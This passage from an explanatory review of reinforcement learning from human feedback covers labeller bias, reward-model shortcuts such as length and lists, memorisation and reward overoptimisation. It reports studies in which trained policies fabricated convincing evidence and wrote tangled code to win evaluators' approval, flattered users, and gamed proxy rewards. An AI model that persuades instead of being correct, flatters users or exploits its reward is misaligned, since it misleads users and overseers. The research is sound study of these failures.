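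More optimisation doesn't always bring more sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-n sampling, the selected answers gave in less often to a user's wrong suggestion and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, the language model repeated more of those mistakes and tailored its feedback more to what the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be the only source.

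The researchers also put a request for truthful answers before the conversations that the reward model scored, and best-of-n sampling with those scores gave less sycophantic answers. This suggests that the reward model could partly distinguish true answers from agreeable ones.

### Training can make errors harder to find

The experiments so far mostly measured how people judge answers that nobody had yet optimised for their approval. Wen and colleagues, whose training raised approval but barely changed correctness, also measured whether evaluators became worse at catching errors. These evaluators had better conditions than many labellers get. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge reading-comprehension answers, and 10 students who knew Python to judge programs. Everyone practised first, and the researchers dropped people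 who were careless or too ready to agree with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and had up to three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

The approval column in the table below shows how many percentage points approval changed by after training. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
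|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on untimed judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two models' answers. In the first of the three cases, the evaluators did worse than chance.

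The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. On the reading questions they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after training, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

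Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted something irrelevant. After training, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one argument, the policy made up figures about the economics of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

After training, the programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, which the wrong programs tended to pass. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

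When the reward measured actual correctness, training made answers more correct, and evaluators' tendency to accept wrong ones increased much less. This points to the imperfect rewards as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Both policies had about 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading chatbots, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But it isn't obvious that a more capable model's wrong answers would be easier to catch.

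### Users like being told they are right

Labellers have no stake in most of the questions they judge, but users often do, and developers can learn from users' ratings too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

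The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title as the published version and very similar results, people affirmed the user in 39% of answers to general requests for advice. The models averaged about 86%, which is 47 percentage points higher and more than twice as often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models in the published version were 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

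The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies, which aren't a neutral standard of good advice. A second comparison in the preprint is harder to dismiss. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted that the writer was at fault in every post, but the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

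To test how such answers affect people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. The preprint describes two of them. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it, and saw a reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the human consensus against them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm people about as often as commercial models do, and another not to.

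After the live conversations, people who had used the affirming version rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. In both experiments, people rated the quality of the affirming answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

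The participants only answered a questionnaire, and the researchers didn't check whether they later apologised. Each participant also rated only one version, so nobody chose the affirming answer over the other. But a developer who compared the average ratings would conclude that the affirming model was better.

The affirming answers also mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and were less likely to discuss that person's point of view. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel presumably already knows their own side, so the other person's point of view may have been the most useful thing the model could offer.

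### Would better conditions change the choices?

If labellers choose badly because they are rushed or uninformed, developers could give them clearer instructions, better tools, more time or more training. The evidence suggests that some of these help more than others.

Detailed instructions for labellers have the best record. In the copying experiment, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers' pick of the best of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, and with each other about 60% of the time. That gap disappeared in the later project by Stiennon and colleagues, which gave labellers the detailed guidance and feedback described earlier. But that project also had labellers compare pairs of summaries instead of sets of four, and it changed other things as well, so instructions may not explain the whole improvement.

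A checklist can change how people judge answers. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers went through a list of possible errors before they rated an answer's overall quality. For almost every kind of error, their ratings tracked the errors more closely than did those of people who never saw the list. A developer could use a checklist to make accuracy count for more in the labels, at least where labellers notice the mistakes.

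Noticing errors is harder. The labellers' checklist included instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they still flagged only about a fifth as many ordinary answers as the researchers did. The task paid £0.60 for two answers, which at the median hourly rate allows less than three minutes to check both for seven kinds of error, so the result doesn't show that search is useless. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes and could run the code, though that only helps if they think of the right test. They accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training.

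More time seems to help people find the truth. The official answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But careful labels alone didn't stop the policy from learning to be persuasive instead of correct. Training against a reward model that learned from untimed judgements (first row of the table above) increased evaluators' mistaken verdicts by more than training against one that learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The evaluators in that test still had only three minutes, so people with more time might have caught the errors.

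It is difficult to isolate the effect of expertise in these results. Hosking and his colleagues found far more errors than their crowdworkers did, but they probably had more time and certainly had more interest in the outcome. Wen and colleagues screened evaluators for skill but did not compare skilled evaluators with unskilled ones. Their experienced programmers made fewer mistakes than their readers, but the programmers had a different task and a longer time limit.

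Developers can also ask more people to compare each pair of answers, a remedy Sharma and colleagues suggest for sycophancy. How much this helps depends on how often each person is right. If five independent labellers each have a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time, which is worse than asking a single labeller.

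Ziegler and colleagues' labellers followed instructions that didn't mention copying, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers would have lost money by looking everything up. It would be unfair to blame carelessness for most of labellers' preference for answers that look good. A developer who wants accurate labels can pay for checking and tell labellers what to check.

That won't help much when the answer flatters the person rating it. Cheng and colleagues' participants had plenty of facts about their own quarrels, and nothing suggests that haste made them rate the affirming answers highly. The Reddit voters had only the writer's account, but they had no part in the dispute and were much more willing to say that the writer was wrong. For personal advice, a developer may get better labels from a disinterested stranger than from the user.

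## What the reward model picks up from the labels

If labellers judge answers by appearance, a reward model trained on their labels learns to score them that way too. The model can also rely on superficial features more than the labellers did, because correctly predicting their choices lowers the loss regardless of which features the prediction is based on.

### Why shortcuts are worth learning

A shortcut feature is a surface property, such as length, that correlates with being chosen but doesn't make an answer better. A reward model can detect length without having learned anything about the subject, and nearly every pair of answers differs in length. Length is also some evidence of quality, since an answer that covers more of the question usually needs more words. Most qualities that make an answer useful lack at least one of these advantages. For example, the correctness of a date matters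 in only some pairs, and the reward model can judge it only if it has learned the date.

Suppose, for illustration, that one answer is noticeably longer in 90% of pairs, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. In 5% of pairs, exactly one answer contains a factual error, and the accurate one wins 80% of the time. A reward model that has learned nothing gives each answer a 0.5 probability of winning, for an average loss of 0.693. Learning a bonus for length lowers that average by 0.018. Learning to penalise errors lowers it by 0.010, or by only 0.005 if the model can detect just half of them. Accuracy predicts the choice much better in the pairs where it differs, but learning the length bonus lowers the average loss about two to four times as much.

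A reward model can learn to reward both accuracy and length. In this example, accuracy would add ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, to an answer's score, and length would add ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A short accurate answer would therefore beat a long wrong one if the reward model detected the error. If it didn't, the wrong answer would score higher because it was longer. Rewarding length therefore does most harm on questions where the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

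The Bradley-Terry loss adds to the problem because it keeps falling as the score gap widens on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.13 at a gap of 2, and it never reaches zero. For example, with 100 easy pairs at a gap of 1 and 10 hard pairs that the model ranks wrongly by half a point, widening all the easy gaps to 2 lowers the total loss by 18.6 without correcting any rankings. Correcting the 10 hard pairs, so that the right answer leads by half a point, lowers the total by only 5.

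Each hard pair changes the reward model more than each easy pair does, but there are more easy pairs, and they may all change it in the same direction. The simplest way to widen the score gaps in many pairs at once is to give more weight to something the preferred answers have in common, such as length. That weight then applies to every other pair too, including those where the shorter answer is better.

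### When both answers are equally good

When a label marks one of two equally good answers as better, the reward model can lower its loss only by giving weight to some difference in their wording.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep improving a reward model while the policy trains, without collecting new labels. For comparison, they tried a method in which the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model is trained to widen the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. In one example, the prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The highest-scoring answer was "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.719, and the lowest was "Color cinematography", at 7.469.

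A reward gap of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% chance that an evaluator prefers the first answer, and training raises that chance. Because both answers are correct, it can only do so by rewarding some other difference, such as the longer phrase or the plainer words.

Wang and colleagues instead propose a method that also learns what score to expect for each prompt. Here that was 5.375, so both answers count as good and training doesn't set them against each other. They argue that the simpler method makes the reward model overfit to superficial differences, but their results only partly fit that explanation. Averaged over six tests of reward models, the simpler method barely changed the original score of 76.0, while theirs raised it to 76.7 with one policy and 77.3 with another. Yet on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, the simpler method improved accuracy from 80.0 to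 at least 81.0. The example shows how an equal pair can teach wording, but it is less clear how much damage such pairs did.

The reward model's own scores, not a human labeller, decided which answer in this pair was better. But labellers face the same situation when they must choose between two equally good answers. If they choose at random, the effects of wording mostly cancel out over many pairs, although a reward model can still memorise individual labels. If they usually choose the tidier answer, the reward model learns to score tidy answers higher.

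Near-ties seem to be common in Anthropic's public dataset. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each answer in the dataset was helpful and whether it was harmless. In 73% of pairs, these judgements gave no reason to prefer either answer. Yes-or-no judgements are crude, so some of those pairs probably did have a better answer. But when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either.

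### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit a label by learning a rule that also works on new pairs, or by memorising that pair. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) distinguishes the two by comparing reward models that had trained on a pair with reward models that hadn't.

They used two of the broad collections of preferences described earlier. PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs. Its users rated answers from 1 to 100, and the answers to their opening messages came from 21 models. Community Alignment supplied about 137,000 pairs from roughly 770 people in India and the United States who chatted in English. A single Llama model generated all the answers in that collection.

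For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data. Every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. They divided the data by user, so no reward model trained on some of a person's choices and then faced a test on the rest. They could then calculate each pair's counterfactual memorisation:

average P(chosen beats rejected) when the pair is in the training data − average P(chosen beats rejected) when it is not.

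If the reward models give the chosen answer a 90% chance after training on the pair and a 60% chance after training without it, the value is 0.3. A value near zero can mean the models predict the choice well either way or badly either way, so the researchers also looked at the two averages separately. The models predicted the choice well either way for most pairs, and high values were rare.

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They used these features, along with the datasets' information about users and models, to train a small neural network to predict how well the reward models would do on each pair. The table shows how much some groups of features contributed to the predictions for PRISM. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

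| Features | Influence when the pair is in training | Influence when it is held out |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| How strongly the user preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Compliance, refusals, disclaimers and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The row on strength of preference supports the first conclusion Verhoeven and colleagues draw, that reward models memorise the wrong pairs. Reward models did better on pairs they had trained on when the user's ratings were further apart. On held-out pairs, strength of preference made little difference except at the extremes. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorise the close or controversial ones. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the opposite pattern to the loss, which falls when the reward model widens the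 gap between its scores on a pair with a clear winner.

That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The training loss for PRISM included a term based on the user's ratings, which may explain part of the pattern. Meta had found that such a term helps on pairs with a clear winner and hurts on similar ones. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. But Community Alignment users only picked a favourite, so the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from cases where several people answered the same prompt. Only about 2% of conversations began with a shared prompt. The "easy" pairs were easy for the person who chose, but they may not have been easy for the reward models, which did little better on these pairs when they hadn't seen them.

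Reward models also learned details of how each dataset was put together. In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models scored some language models' answers consistently higher than others', in an order that closely matched users' own ratings. When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular language model, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

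This shortcut works well within the dataset because better models write better answers. It doesn't help when training a policy, because every answer comes from that same policy. Rewarding the style of a popular model would mostly teach the policy to imitate that style. The shortcut also inflates accuracy on held-out pairs, since those come from the same 21 models. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend tests that leave out whole models or whole groups of users.

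In Community Alignment, the reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people made up 14% of users, and nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment that aimed to include more people with less schooling. The researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorised traces of the recruitment wave. But wave and education almost coincide in this dataset, so their effects are hard to separate. These users may have wanted different answers, in which case the reward models failed to learn the preferences of a minority.

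Length and compliance (whether an answer does what the user asked) influenced the reward models about twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs. On held-out pairs, the models tended to prefer the longer, more complex and more compliant answer. They could correctly rank pairs where a user had chosen a short answer or a refusal, but often only after training on those particular pairs. They didn't learn from these exceptions how to tell when a short answer is better.

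A second analysis, which used an algorithm to find the features instead of choosing them in advance, gave similar results for PRISM. The pairs that reward models got right whether or not they had seen them in training tended to have long, neutral, compliant answers. In the pairs they had to memorise, the chosen answer was brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs on which they were mediocre either way often involved opinionated answers to political questions, where the better answer depends on who is asking. The same analysis found few clear differences in Community Alignment, perhaps because one model wrote all the answers in that dataset.

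An answer that a policy writes late in training is always new to the reward model, so the held-out column of the table is the relevant one. If a user asks which year a treaty was signed, the best answer is probably the year. A reward model that has learned to accept one-word answers only for the questions it was trained on will score a paragraph higher than the year alone.

These reward models had only one billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only about 2% as many weights as the full model has. A less thorough repeat on PRISM with three billion parameters gave similar results, but much larger models could behave differently. The researchers trained for three passes over the data to study memorisation, although accuracy was highest after the first. Accuracy then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after the first pass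 would probably see less memorisation. Each pair was missing from only five subsets, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy.

These findings are all associations. Long answers differ from short ones in many ways, and the reward models might have been responding to any of them. To find out whether length itself raises the score, a researcher has to change the length of an answer and keep everything else the same.

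### Reward models and people judge the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They built counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. GPT-4o first answered a question, then rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, for instance by writing "hemodynamic homeostasis" where a plain answer would mention healthy blood pressure. Finally, it rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

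The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used technical questions about language processing, which call for specific answers. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged the pairs for four features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those needed specialist knowledge.

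They then scored the same pairs with four reward models of between 2 and 27 billion parameters and calculated two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the exaggerated version a higher score. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which its ranking differs from the human majority's. A good reward model's skew should be close to the human skew, which may not be 50% because people may like or dislike a feature. Its miscalibration should be close to zero.

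The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs. They preferred the longer version in 60.1%, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they didn't favor jargon overall, but people chose it in only 20.9%. The reward models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.

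Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features, but was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. If two evaluators chose the jargon version 47.5% and 20.9% of the time, and their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs. So on jargon, the reward models' choices were no closer to people's than unrelated choices would have been.

The responses in one vagueness pair answer a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific version describes how researchers fine-tune neural networks on ambiguous dialogues and teach them to recognise what kind of clarification a user needs. The vague version lists headings such as "Diverse Applications" and ends by "touching upon a wide range of methodologies, applications". Most of the human evaluators preferred the specific version, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

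The two versions in this example also differ in layout: the specific one is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a bulleted list, a format these reward models strongly favoured. An instruction to touch on many aspects of a topic tends to produce a list, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. A counterfactual pair isolates a feature only to the extent that the rewriting leaves everything else unchanged. Even so, the people who judged this pair saw the same list and didn't prefer the vague version.

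Human judges also agree more about some features than about others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. For length the rate was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the verdicts were unanimous. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, although the judges could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. A reward model that disagrees with such a weak majority may not be wrong. For vagueness, about 57% of verdicts were unanimous, but the judges were researchers who knew what the experiment was about.

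The paper summarizes these preferences as the correlation between an answer having an exaggerated feature and being preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's choices. With pairs like these, an evaluator would normally get +0.36 by choosing the exaggerated version 68% of the time and −0.12 by choosing it 44% of the time. The separate correlation for length is harder to interpret because it was 0.67 for the reward model, whereas choosing the longer version 60.1% of the time would normally give about 0.20.

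### Are reward models shallower than their labellers?

These results suggest that a reward model can favour shallow answers more than its labellers do, but the people in the experiment weren't the ones who labelled its training data. All four reward models had learned from the Skywork collection, about 80,000 preference pairs drawn from several existing datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues call its chosen answers human choices but don't report how many pairs people labelled. If language models supplied most of the labels, the reward models may have accurately learned the preferences of AI judges. In the same experiments, language models acting as judges were also miscalibrated.

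A better test is to compare the reward models with their own training labels, whoever supplied them. The researchers did this with a sample of 2,500 training pairs, and the results varied by feature. People in the experiment favoured neither length nor vagueness, and the training labels showed about the same pattern. The reward models nevertheless scored long and vague answers higher. They seem to fit their labels badly, rewarding these shallow features more than the labels justify.

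Jargon is a different case, because answers with jargon tended to be preferred in the training data, while the people in the experiment disliked it. The reward models may have learned the labels correctly, but the labels didn't represent what readers want. The comparison is rough because answers in ordinary training pairs differ in many ways at once, and an answer with more jargon may also have been more accurate.

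Reward models scored the version with exaggerated structure higher about as often as people preferred it, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The training labels also favoured structure. A reward model that perfectly matched the majority human preference would therefore push a policy toward lists just as hard, so any problem with lists doesn't come from reward models distorting people's preferences.

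The reward models chose the more sycophantic version about as often as people did, if anything less often, but they differed from people on which pairs, disagreeing with the majority on 40.6% of them. A developer who checked only how often a reward model favours sycophantic answers would miss the disagreement.

The memorisation results also suggest that reward models don't exaggerate people's liking for agreement. Sycophancy features had almost no influence on how well the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues performed, with one exception. When a user had chosen an answer that accepted their framing without question over one that didn't, the reward models were less likely to predict the choice on unseen pairs. Reward models that overrated agreement would have predicted those choices easily. People's own liking for agreement, as Sharma and colleagues measured it, may be enough to explain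 why training makes chatbots flattering.

In these experiments, the reward models became considerably better calibrated on vagueness after they were retrained on pairs in which the vaguer answer loses, so a reward model can learn to judge this feature better.

### Labels that a reward model doesn't learn

A reward model can also fail to learn some of the labels in its training data. Revel and colleagues measured how often this happened by comparing two versions of a small public reward model with 435 million parameters. One had trained on three datasets about other tasks, such as summarising, and the other had trained on those plus the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset.

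The reward model agreed with 57% of that dataset's labels before training on them and 74% afterwards. It still scored the rejected answer higher in the other 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it agreed with the label before training but not afterwards.

The researchers compared the reward model and the labels with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness to see which was more likely to be wrong. The last column below appears to cover only pairs where those judgements favoured one answer.

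| Reward model's choice before and after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Matched it only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched it only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched it | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo also usually disagreed with the labels that the reward model never learned. Many of these labels may be mistakes, which would fit with the workers' poor agreement with the researchers in Bai and colleagues' project. If so, not learning them was the correct result.

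The other possibility is that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share preferences that the labellers didn't have. Both are language models that learned from large amounts of text before preference training, and Revel and colleagues suspect that this gave them similar standards for a good answer. They couldn't test this because they didn't have access to the original training text. If they are right, some of a reward model's shallow preferences come from the language model it started as. That could also help explain why the Skywork reward models favour long and vague answers when their labels didn't.

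Training on people's choices reduced one such preference, the one for eloquence. The researchers estimated how many points each feature added to a score with the other features held constant. After training on Anthropic's dataset, eloquence added 0.81 points, down from 1.40, while harmlessness added 2.09, up from −0.85. Most of what the reward model learned from the data was what its designers intended.

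The reward model remained slightly sensitive to tone. When the researchers had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The only feature with a clear effect was how positive the text sounded. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by about 13% if the chosen answer became less positive, and by about 12% if the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, and measuring them relied on one language model to reword the answers and another to classify them. Some of the classifications changed when the researchers tried different models.

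## How training against the reward turns a slight preference into a habit

A reward model's bias toward a positive tone or a longer answer may change any single score only slightly. But the same small bonus applies across thousands of prompts, and each training step pushes the policy a little further toward answers with that feature. How far the policy moves depends on the size of the bonus, the strength of the KL penalty, and how common the feature was before training.

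### How half a point reaches 94% of answers

For any fixed reward and any β, exactly one policy maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. It gives each answer the probability

reference model's probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is a number, specific to the prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If π* stands for this policy, some algebra turns the objective for any policy π into

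β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero only when π is identical to π*.

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers open by praising the question, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that does. As in the earlier example of hedging, a 62% preference among labellers is enough to produce this bonus. If the answers don't differ in any other way that affects the score, the formula gives these results:

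| β | Odds of praise multiplied by | Share of answers with praise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

The labellers' own odds of choosing praise were 62 to 38, or about 1.65. With β at 1, training multiplies the policy's odds by that number once. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by that number ten times over. So labellers who were close to indifferent end up with a policy that praises nearly everyone. (A β of 0.1 is not weak or strong in itself, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.)

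Small bonuses also combine. If five unrelated features each appear in 10% of the reference model's answers and each add half a point to the reward, one answer in 100,000 has all five before training. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy produces such answers about 75% of the time.

Rare answers can matter too, because the optimal policy weights each answer by an exponential of its reward. If the reference model would give an answer once in a million draws and the reward model overrates it by 2 points, then with β at 0.1 the optimal policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time. Real training is less thorough, since algorithms such as PPO only approximate the optimum and can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. Still, a few large errors on rare answers can do more damage than the reward model's average accuracy would suggest.

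### Summaries that scored higher and got worse

To see how this training affects real quality, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisers against one early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' choices.

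One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", then mentions harm to his fitness and studies, includes profanity, and ends with a plea for change. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a rent dispute follow the same template, down to the misspellings. The summaries keep the rough gist of each post, but the policy now writes them all in more or less the same way.

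This policy's KL divergence from the reference model was 250, which is extreme: drawing 60,000 answers and keeping the best gives a divergence of about 10. Nobody would release such a policy, but its quirks help show what the reward model overvalued. For example, many of its summaries end by begging for help. In a separate test, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project usually scored a summary higher when it ended with "What should I do?", even on posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter version usually scored summaries lower with that ending.

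The finished policy stayed much closer to the reference model, and the evidence that it was damaged is weaker. The larger reward model agreed with individual labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries written by the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and on 62% of pairs written by the policy afterwards. But labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%. Perhaps the summaries had become closer in quality and so harder to rank.

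Fixed formulas can fail in the same way as learned rewards. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised summaries for ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### Where more training starts to hurt

Locating the turning point precisely would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Since the gold model could score any answer without more human labels, they could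 track true quality, as the experiment defined it, through both its rise and its fall.

They measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed two simple formulas:

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a and b are constants the researchers fitted to the results. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation later reduces it.

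The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt. Half of that gain takes only three or four draws. Most of the benefit comes early, so a developer who stops well before the peak gives up little.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. With 100 draws, the winner was "A tornado is usually a swirling cloud of swirling air", followed by some stray text. The proxy scored the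 tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. With 30,000 draws, the winner was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model's scores weren't fully reliable for riddles either.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why quality falls. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scorers would partly select answers whose scores were raised by noise, so quality would improve less than the score. If noise and true quality varied equally, half of the apparent gain would be real. But more optimisation would never make the answers worse. Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the policy changes, as it does when answers become so long that extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen optimised policies write such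 long answers in other InstructGPT experiments.

Larger proxies were less prone to this. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for proxies of every size, but b shrank steadily as they grew, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

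A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training earlier. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

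KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges rated the two methods' summaries about equally at any given average reward.

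The experiment measures only one kind of failure, in which the proxy mispredicts the gold model's scores. Those scores are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out labellers' own mistakes. The gap between approval and correctness that Wen and colleagues found would add to the failure measured here.

Gao and his co-authors couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from the reference model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

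√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two limits the gain, so letting the policy move much further than log M brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Log M grows slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it from 9.2 to 11.5, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 12%.

The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent random draw, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. This is clearly false of real answers, and a reward model would be nearly useless if it were true. Yet the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model in place of people, so nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for human labels.

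Direct preference optimisation also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality and finds that the reinforcement learning formula above fits those verdicts well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance, but it didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only shortcut involved. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to the reference, relied more on simple features such as length.

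### When training makes a model more agreeable

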